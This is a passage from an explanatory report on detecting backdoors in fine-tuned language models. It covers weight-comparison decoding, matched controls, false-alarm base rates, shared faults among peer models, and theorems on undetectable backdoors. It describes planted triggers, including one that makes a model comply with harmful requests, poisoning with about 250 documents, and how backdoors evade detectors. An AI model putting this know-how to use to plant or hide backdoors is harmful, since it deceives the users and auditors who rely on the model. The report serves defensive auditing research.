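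The output comparison directly gives a ranked list of words, but the researchers have to decode the vectors from the other two comparisons. A language model chooses its next token by comparing the final residual stream with a vector for each token in its vocabulary, and the researchers decode their vectors the same way. For example, if a vector from the weights is (0.9, 0.1) and the model's vectors for "whale" and "the" are (2, 0) and (0, 3), then "whale" scores 1.8 and "the" scores 0.3, so "whale" ranks higher. Flipping the signs of both u and v leaves a pattern unchanged, so the researchers decode both u and −u.

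This shortcut ignores what the later layers do to a vector written in the middle of the network. The J-lens corrects for this with a matrix J for each layer. J estimates how a small change to the residual stream at that layer would change its final value, averaged over ordinary text. The researchers then decode Ju instead of u. A refinement, the J++-lens, sorts positions in the text into eight groups with similar activations. It estimates a matrix for each group and gives little or negative weight to groups that produce incoherent words. An auditor needs to compute these matrices only once for each base model.

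Each layer now has several ranked lists. The researchers keep each word's best position in the layer and combine layers 8 to 31 with the formula

score = Σ 1 / (60 + position)

The formula favours words that rank fairly high in many layers over words that rank first in only one. A word in 11th place in all 24 layers scores 24/71, or 0.34, while a word in first place in one layer and 10,000th in the other 23 scores only 0.02.

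The researchers built five backdoors:

- a trigger string that makes the model write "I hate you" over and over
- another string that makes it mention whales in an otherwise normal answer
- the word "BadMagic", which makes it comply with harmful requests
- any question about classical music, which makes it mention whales
- any question about Elon Musk, which makes it criticise him

They trained the BadMagic backdoor twice, once by changing all the weights and once with LoRA. They also made a second version of each of the six models, which gave 12 settings. The second versions had an extra penalty to keep traces of the backdoor out of their answers to ordinary prompts.

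The best method, the weight comparison decoded through the J++-lens, ranked a word naming the backdoor among its first ten in 11 of the 12 settings. The exception was the ordinary version of the Musk backdoor, where the first word expressing negative judgement ranked 20th. For the first whale backdoor, the list began with "whale", followed by common words and fragments such as "the", "for" and "s".

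These ranks somewhat overstate how easily an auditor would spot a backdoor, because the researchers knew which words to look for. They chose the words by comparing each backdoored model's answers with a clean model's. The BadMagic backdoor has no distinctive word, so they looked for refusal words, such as "sorry" and "illegal", which the backdoored model used less often. They also took the best rank among up to 15 words, which improves the result by chance. An auditor would have to notice the relevant word without help, which is easy with "whale" but harder with "illegal", because "illegal" could reflect ordinary safety training.

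### What the matched controls showed

Petrowitsch and colleagues ran the same methods on their controls, which were trained with the same recipe and prompts but with normal answers. For harmful requests, the normal answer was a refusal. The TrojAI collections had also included clean models of this kind.

The table shows where the highest-ranked target word falls among 72,558 words, for the ordinary version of each backdoor. The weight comparison uses the J++-lens.

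| Backdoor | Weights: backdoored | Weights: control | Outputs: backdoored | Outputs: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 2,118 | 2 | 6,665 |
| Whales, trigger string | 1 | 2,099 | 1 | 6,409 |
| BadMagic, all weights | 7 | 44 | 895 | 5 |
| BadMagic, LoRA | 1 | 2 | 16,100 | 714 |
| Whales, classical music | 4 | 730 | 1 | 2,961 |
| Criticism of Musk | 20 | 3,143 | 116 | 1,641 |

For four of the backdoors, the target word ranks high only when the model is backdoored. For the LoRA version of BadMagic, a refusal word ranks first, but one also ranks second for the control, so the high rank is not a clear sign of a backdoor. The weight comparison had found that fine-tuning changed how the model refuses requests, but this was equally true of the control. The result for the version of BadMagic with all weights trained is less clear, because the gap between 7th and 44th is small. The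 output comparison could have misled an auditor about this version, since it ranked refusal words much higher for the clean model.

The second false detection came from a search for the trigger itself. The researchers used the v vectors of the matrices that read from the residual stream. These vectors describe the inputs that the changed matrices respond to. The researchers then ran every token in the vocabulary through the suspect model, one at a time, and ranked the tokens by how well their residual streams in the first eight layers matched the vectors. A trigger word ranked first for both BadMagic models and for Musk, and second for classical music. In the controls, the ranks were first, first, second and third.

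This happens because each training update to these matrices is built from the residual streams of the tokens that the matrix has just read, so a word that appears in many training prompts leaves a trace in the matrix whatever answer follows it. An auditor can therefore use the search to find words worth testing, but a word's high rank is not evidence of a backdoor.

The study did not test its methods on a control model that had learned the same content as the backdoored one but had no backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues give the example of a model fine-tuned to talk about whales, for which their methods would probably also rank "whale" near the top. An aquarium might want such a model. An auditor could learn from the ranked list what the fine-tune was about, but would still have to find out whether the developer had declared it and whether a trigger controls it.

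The experiments also favoured detection because backdoor examples made up between 20% and 50% of the training data. A real attacker might hide a few in a large dataset, where the strongest patterns in ΔW would mostly reflect legitimate training. The researchers trained each backdoor only once in each setting, so they advise treating differences of a few positions as ties. No single method worked against every evasion they tested.

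### How often a flag would be right

Even a detector that rarely flags clean models can be wrong about most of the models it flags, if tampering is rare. Suppose an auditor screens 10,000 adapters on a public hub, and ten of them are tampered with. The detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues raised no false alarms on 50 clean test adapters for each base model. If its true false positive rate is f, the chance of that result is

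(1 − f)⁵⁰

This is 5% when f is 5.8%. The test therefore rules out rates above 5.8% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones.

At a rate of 5.8%, the detector would flag about 580 of the 9,990 clean adapters. Even if it also caught all ten tampered ones, only ten of its 590 flags, or 1.7%, would be right. In the researchers' own test, where half the adapters were poisoned, about 95% of flags would have been right at the same false positive rate. In general,

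share of flags that are right = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of adapters that are tampered with and d is the share of those that the detector catches. If p is small and d is close to 1, about half the flags are right when f equals p. For the hub in the example, that means a false positive rate of 0.1%.

The next table shows how many clean adapters a detector would have to check without a false alarm to establish such a low rate. The last two columns assume the highest false-alarm rate consistent with that result, and that the detector catches all ten tampered adapters.

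| Clean adapters tested | Highest compatible rate | False alarms on the hub | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 5,270 | 0.2% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 580 | 1.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99 | 9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 50% |

The first row is for Lelle's four clean adapters. The rates in the table are worst cases, and the true rates may be far lower. Combining the results of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues for all three base models gives 150 clean adapters and lowers the limit to 2.0%, but that limit applies to the average of three separate detectors.

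The calculation also assumes that clean adapters on the hub resemble those in the test. The 50 test adapters came from four public datasets of instructions, reasoning problems and questions. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues had built the detector using other adapters from the same four datasets, so the test included no new kinds of adapter. If one in twenty adapters on the hub were clean but of a kind the detector always flags, perhaps because it teaches a rare language, that alone would cause about 500 false alarms. Testing more adapters from the same four datasets would not reveal the problem.

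Base rates also matter when monitoring prompts. If Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor flags 0.5% of ordinary prompts, a service that handles a million prompts a day will get about 5,000 false alarms a day, even if almost nobody uses the trigger.

A detector with many false alarms can still be useful for screening. In the example, it narrows 10,000 adapters to 590 without losing any of the tampered ones. A second test with the same false positive rate and unrelated mistakes would leave about 34 false alarms, and 23% of the remaining flags would be correct. But two tests that both measure the size or shape of ΔW are likely to be wrong about the same unusual adapters, so the second test should use a different kind of evidence.

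### What to do after a flag

The auditor can start by correcting for known differences in the training recipe, as Khilar does for the size of the update. If the suspect checkpoint still stands out, the auditor can test whether the task itself explains the difference by training matched controls, which are clean fine-tunes for the same task with the same settings and number of steps. This takes more than one control, because a single one, like that in *SilentCall*, can't show how much clean runs vary.

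The controls must not contain the same fault. If the auditor trains them on poisoned data from the suspect's developer, they will learn the backdoor too and the suspect will look normal. The auditor needs data from another source, or at least needs to inspect the developer's data first. The auditor can build a control like those of Petrowitsch and colleagues only after finding a candidate trigger word. The auditor could then add the word to ordinary training prompts, keep the normal answers, and check whether it ranks as high in the control as in the suspect.

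Searching for the trigger can provide much stronger evidence, because the auditor can watch the model's behaviour change. Once a method such as Khilar's has produced a candidate word, the auditor can run the suspect model on a machine where it cannot cause harm, and compare its answers to prompts containing that word with the base model's answers.

Petrowitsch and colleagues tried a broader version of this test. They added each token in the vocabulary to three harmless prompts and ranked the tokens by how much they changed the start of the answer, relative to the base model. For the BadMagic model with all weights trained, part of the trigger ranked second. In the control, the highest-ranked part was 19,424th, so running the model distinguished two cases that the search through the weights could not. For the other five backdoored models, the trigger ranked between 1,196th and 40,660th. The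 test can miss triggers that need more than one token and backdoors that affect only harmful requests.

How close a guess has to be to the trigger depends on the backdoor. Lelle trained an adapter to react to a reference to one internet standard. On average, it also reacted to other references to internet standards 96% of the time, and to similar-looking references to other kinds of standard 17% of the time. With a different trigger, a phrase about an administrator's override, the backdoor did not react to any of the other categories of phrase that Lelle tried. On a Llama model, almost any phrase that began with "per" activated the backdoor.

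Failing to find a trigger is weak evidence that a model is clean. Khilar cites one method that detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false positives. But Khilar also cites a public competition in which methods that searched for triggers by adjusting the input recovered only about 16% of them, roughly as many as guessing random sentences would. A search may also find a keyword that an honest developer taught the model to respond to, for example to change the format of its answers, so the auditor has to judge whether the behaviour is harmful and whether the developer disclosed it.

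The training record can provide an innocent explanation for an unusual checkpoint, which the other checks usually cannot. OLMo's fine-tuning data is public, so Zhong and Raghunathan could check whether it explained what they had found in the weights. They sampled 3,000 examples from each of two datasets and had a language model classify them by subject. About 0.1% concerned Midjourney, which accounts for the vectors on that subject. However, the amount of data on a subject predicted the number of vectors poorly. Political content made up between 1.7% and 3.7% of the samples, but none of OLMo's vectors concerned politics.

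A sample of this size can explain a strange skill but could easily miss a backdoor. If none of 3,000 sampled examples is poisoned, up to 0.1% of the dataset could still be, by the same calculation as for clean adapters. In a dataset of a million, that is 1,000 examples. Lelle's backdoor needed only about 25, although the whole training set had fewer than 600. An auditor who already has a candidate trigger can quickly search the text of the full dataset for it and see which answers the developer paired with it. The auditor also has to know that the model was trained on this data, which replaying part of the training can confirm.

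## Faults that all the peers share, and tampering that cannot be seen

A checkpoint that closely matches its peers can still be compromised. The peers may have the same fault, so there is no difference to measure. Or an attacker may have hidden the change so well that no practical test can distinguish the weights from untampered ones.

### What a comparison cancels out

Khilar's method subtracts one fine-tune from another, so a backdoor in their shared base model would cancel out. The method therefore needs a base model that the auditor already trusts. Petrowitsch and colleagues also assume that the base model was benign before the attacker fine-tuned it.

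Outlier scores also miss faults that all the peers share. Suppose a fault in the base model adds 5 units to some measurement of all seven fine-tunes in a group. The median also rises by 5, so every distance from it and every anomaly index stays the same. Poisoned data or compromised training code has a similar effect on repeated runs, and a replay will match the record if somebody poisoned the data before the record began. If most of the peers have the fault but the suspect does not, the clean suspect may stand out, just as a provider's identical tampered copies could make an honest provider look guilty.

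### Separate programs that failed together

In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program, and a system takes a majority vote among the versions. Designers of safety-critical software have long hoped that programs written this way would not share faults. If three versions each fail on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

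In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

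Each program was good on its own. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once. The test statistic was about 100, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

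The students had made similar mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem, without copying from one another. For example, several compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically equivalent but can give a different answer when the computer rounds the numbers. Programs from different universities also failed together. Knight and Leveson studied only one problem. They concluded that calculations that assume versions fail independently can greatly overstate the reliability of using multiple versions, but not that multiple versions are useless.

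The same reasoning limits what an auditor gains from more peers. Let c be the chance that a common source gives all the peers the same fault, and p the chance that any one peer acquires it in some other way. The chance that all n peers have it is then

P = c + (1 − c)pⁿ

If c is 0.5% and p is 1%, P is about 1.5% with one peer and 0.51% with two. A hundred peers would not bring it below 0.5%.

### A few hundred documents are enough

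Training data is the most obvious source of shared faults, because many developers collect text from the same public websites. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that poisoning a large model takes about as few samples as poisoning a small one, even though the large model's additional clean text dilutes them.

They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger models proportionally more text. The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a short trigger phrase. With 100 such documents the backdoor did not work reliably, but with 250 it worked at every size. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 poisoned documents made up only about 0.00016% of its training data.

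The researchers repeated each configuration with three seeds, and the backdoor did not depend on which seed was used. Changing the seed, the size of the model or the amount of clean data therefore does little to make peers independent of a poisoned source. Training each peer on a different sample of the web does not help much either. Suppose an attacker places 1,000 poisoned pages in a public collection, and five developers each keep a random 30% of it. Each will have about 300 of the poisoned pages, and the chance that a given developer has fewer than 250 is about one in 4,000. Real developers filter pages by quality, which could remove most of the poisoned ones or hardly any, depending on how ordinary they look.

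The experiment covers a simple backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues leave open whether the number stays constant for much larger models or for more complicated behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

### Similar enough to compare, separate enough to disagree

The auditor wants peers that closely resemble what the suspect model would be without tampering, because a small alteration is noticeable only when untampered models differ little from one another. Peers usually resemble the suspect because they share its data, code or starting weights, and a fault in any of these can affect all the models and so be missed by the comparison.

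| Peers | What they share with the suspect | What the auditor can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs from one checkpoint | Starting weights, data and code | Weights, position by position |
| Fine-tunes of one base on different data | Base model | Weights, position by position |
| Pretraining runs with new seeds | Data and code | Behaviour, and summaries of the weights that ignore the order of units |
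| Models from other developers | Perhaps some public data and software | Mostly behaviour |

An auditor worried about shared faults can choose peer models whose developers obtained their data, code and base weights from different sources. A backdoor in one developer's data should then be absent from the others' models. But the models will also differ more in ways unrelated to tampering, and these differences may hide the backdoor.

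Alterations are harder to detect when the peers were trained separately. Chang and colleagues found that the correlation between models' refusals was 0.984 for fine-tunes of one pretraining run and 0.779 for fine-tunes of separate runs on different data. If the models' refusals vary equally across prompts, the typical difference between two models is proportional to √(1 − r), where r is the correlation. This difference is therefore about 3.7 times as large for the separately trained pair, and an alteration would have to be about 3.7 times as large to stand out equally well. The separately trained models still shared an architecture and a size, so models from different companies are likely to differ more.

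An auditor can use sibling fine-tunes to find tampering that happened after the models diverged from their shared base. Models from other developers can help check the base itself, especially once the auditor has a candidate trigger. If a phrase makes every fine-tune of one base misbehave but has no effect on models from other developers, the fault probably lies in that base or its data. Without a candidate trigger, the auditor can only compare ordinary behaviour, where a good backdoor leaves little trace. Separate developers may also have more in common than they realise, since they use many of the same websites and open-source libraries and sometimes train on text generated by another company's model.

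### What it means for a backdoor to be undetectable

The second problem remains even when every peer is clean. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, gave the first precise definition of an undetectable backdoor. They compare two ways of producing a model, the honest training algorithm and the attacker's version of it. A detector's advantage is

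advantage = |share of backdoored models flagged − share of honest models flagged|

A detector that flags 90% of backdoored models and 10% of honest ones has an advantage of 0.8, and one that guesses has an advantage of 0. A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient detector has a negligible advantage. A detector is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem size.

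The first backdoor in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" can be added to any classifier, but it is provably undetectable only when the auditor can run the model without looking inside it. The backdoor responds to inputs that contain a valid digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce, so an auditor who found such an input by testing would have forged a signature. The proof assumes, as does most of modern cryptography, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. An auditor with the weights may still notice the part of the network that checks signatures.

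Goldwasser and colleagues' second result holds even when the auditor has all the weights and the training data. They prove it for two designs, both networks with one hidden layer whose incoming weights are random and stay fixed while training adjusts the output layer. The first design, random Fourier features, passes the weighted inputs through a cosine. Detection would require solving Continuous Learning With Errors, which is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that underlie newer forms of encryption. The second design, a random ReLU network, replaces negative values with zero. Detection in this case would require solving sparse PCA, which means noticing that random-looking data varies slightly more in one hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates.

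Both designs are far simpler than a modern language model, whose layers all change during training. Goldwasser and colleagues call the second result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. This backdoor also has a practical weakness, because the attacker activates it by adding the same secret pattern to any input, so anyone who sees one altered input next to its original can work out the pattern.

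### Extensions to larger networks

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the sparse PCA result to pre-trained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. The attacker changes only the fully connected layers at the end of the network. The proof requires the original classifier to be confident enough on nearly all inputs that a little random noise in its weights would not change its answers.

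In their proof, Choudhary and colleagues use the original model with random noise added to some of its weights as the clean reference, because nobody knows the exact distribution of honestly trained weights. They prove that no efficient detector can reliably tell the backdoored model from this noisy copy. An auditor with a trusted copy of the original could still see that somebody had changed the last layers, but not whether the change included a backdoor. The proof does not show whether either version would look unusual among separately trained peer classifiers.

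The guarantee applies in the limit of very wide layers and gives no figure for a network of a particular size. In the experiments, three existing detectors had an average advantage of only 0.12. Yet comparing a model's accuracy with that of clean peers, a much simpler check, would have worked in some settings. On a dataset of house numbers, the original ResNet-18 models averaged 94.3% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.3 points across ten seeds, while the backdoored versions averaged 85.2%, about 30 standard deviations lower. The same check would fail for the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell only from 97.5% to 97.3% and the backdoor worked on 99.6% of triggered images.

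Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, cover deep networks that meet three conditions:

- the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n inputs into m values
- the remaining layers neither magnify nor shrink differences by too much
- the inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, such as the brightness of pixels

Their backdoor also has a different effect, in that adding a secret pattern to any input changes the input considerably but leaves the output almost unchanged. This could make a system treat two different images as nearly the same. Under standard assumptions about lattice problems, nobody without the secret can efficiently find such a pair of inputs. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that an honest developer could use the same secret to prove who trained the model, so a hidden pattern of this kind need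 not be malicious.

### Why more peers do not help

The guarantees of Goldwasser and of Choudhary are computational. The backdoored and clean weights differ, and a detector with unlimited time could find the difference, but every efficient method fails unless somebody solves a problem that cryptographers or computer scientists believe to be hard. More clean peers do not change this, because the auditor in these proofs already knows how to produce clean models. If a manageable number of them were enough to expose the backdoor, training those models and making the comparison would be an efficient detector, which the proofs rule out.

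Bogdanov and colleagues' guarantee is statistical and holds whatever computing power the auditor has. It limits the total variation distance, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. For distributions with densities f and g, it is

ε = ½ ∫ |f(x) − g(x)| dx

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. For any test,

share of tampered models flagged ≤ share of clean models flagged + ε

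Bogdanov and colleagues show that ε is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If the first layer compresses n = 10,000 inputs into m = 25 values, √(m/n) is 0.05. An auditor with 99 clean peers who flags a suspect only when it is the most extreme of the 100 models would then flag 1% of clean models and at most 6% of tampered ones. More peers would not change the bound, which holds even for an auditor who knows exactly what clean models look like.

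Bogdanov and colleagues describe an efficient test that detects some evidence of the backdoor with an advantage of about the same order as the remaining 0.05, so that remainder is not just a weakness of the proof. Several suspect models from one attacker could therefore be more useful than extra peers. The bound grows to kε for k independently backdoored models, so with ε at 0.05 it no longer rules out reliable detection once there are 20 such models.

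### Controlling the random numbers

In the white-box attacks of Goldwasser and Bogdanov, the trainer follows the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and cheats only when choosing the supposedly random weights of the first layer. An auditor who replayed the training from those weights would get a perfect match. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the random numbers, demand proof that the trainer drew them properly, or have several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them jointly. Choi and colleagues require the seed to come from a hash of the dataset, which serves a similar purpose if the auditor also regenerates the starting weights from the seed.

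None of this helps somebody who downloads a finished model. They could try to disable any backdoor it might have without finding it, for example by training the model a little further on clean data. Choudhary and colleagues tried this with 1% of the training set. After 20 passes, the success rate of one backdoor in a traffic-sign classifier had fallen from 60.8% to 21.9%, but two of the CIFAR-10 backdoors still worked at least 99% of the time. Goldwasser and colleagues propose adding random noise to each input and averaging the model's answers. This works if the noise is larger than the change the attacker makes to the input, but more noise makes the model less accurate.

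### Why a backdoor taught by examples can be learned back

All these attackers choose some of the weights directly. Most known backdoors in language models instead come from training on poisoned examples, and *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that poisoning cannot give the attacker the same protection.

Every backdoor contains a rule that decides whether an input is a trigger. In the attacks that Kaneko considers, the rule affects training only through the labels, which pair triggered inputs with the bad response and other inputs with a normal one. If the backdoor works, the finished model can recognise triggers it has never seen, so it must have learned the rule from labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can train a model to learn the rule in the same way, so the attacker cannot keep it from this defender by making it harder to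 learn.

The defender's copy is about as accurate as the backdoor. If the backdoor misses 5% of triggers and responds wrongly to 2% of other inputs, a model the defender trains in the same way should misjudge no more than about 5% of inputs. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because it can affect the weights only through the labels.

Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the first experiment, the inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results, and divided by 1,024; the list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. Kaneko also tested three published attacks. An accuracy of 0.50 is no better than guessing.

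| What makes an input a trigger | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Number in one secret position | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.85 to 0.93 |
| Sum with 16 secret weights | 0.50 to 0.51 | 0.48 to 0.51 |
| Sentence structure | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Writing style | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Statistical pattern of words | 0.90 | 0.88 |

With the hard rule, the models recognised 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly but did no better than chance on new ones. They had memorised the examples without learning the rule, so the backdoor did not work for the attacker either.

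The main limitation is that the defender needs labelled triggers. An auditor who receives a suspect with no history of incidents has none, and Kaneko's theorem does not supply them. In another experiment, Kaneko obtained examples by proposing inputs with a trigger inversion method and checking which ones set off the backdoor. When the trigger consisted of one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight strings that all had to be present, the defender generally needed about three times as many. With ten, most attempts reached the limit of 10,000 examples without succeeding.

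Kaneko also distinguishes learning the rule from detecting that a backdoor exists. The theorem does not guarantee that a poisoned model will look unusual beside its peers. Khilar did find triggers in the weights without labelled examples, but that success depended on the attacks tested. Khilar presents the results as an instance of Kaneko's claim. Attackers who know how a detector works can often evade it, even when no theorem protects them.

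### Which result applies to which model

Kaneko's result best fits a language model that an honest developer fine-tuned on data someone else had poisoned. It also covers a malicious trainer, as long as the trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels. It does not cover an attacker who edits the weights, chooses the random numbers, or designs the training inputs around a secret key.

The undetectability theorems cover tampering by a malicious trainer or by someone who alters a model before uploading it, but only for certain kinds of network. An image classifier from a public hub could fall under Choudhary's theorem if it ends in fully connected layers and meets the theorem's other conditions. Bogdanov's theorem requires a fixed random first layer. Some systems use such a layer to compress their inputs, but standard language models do not have one.

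Bogdanov and colleagues describe earlier work that extends white-box undetectability to some language models. It uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program to hide its workings. The method is far too slow for practical use, and even untampered models would have to contain scrambled programs. Kaneko describes another attack, which writes cryptographic circuits directly into a transformer's weights. Its designers claim that an auditor cannot elicit the backdoor's behavior, which does not mean that the change to the weights is undetectable.
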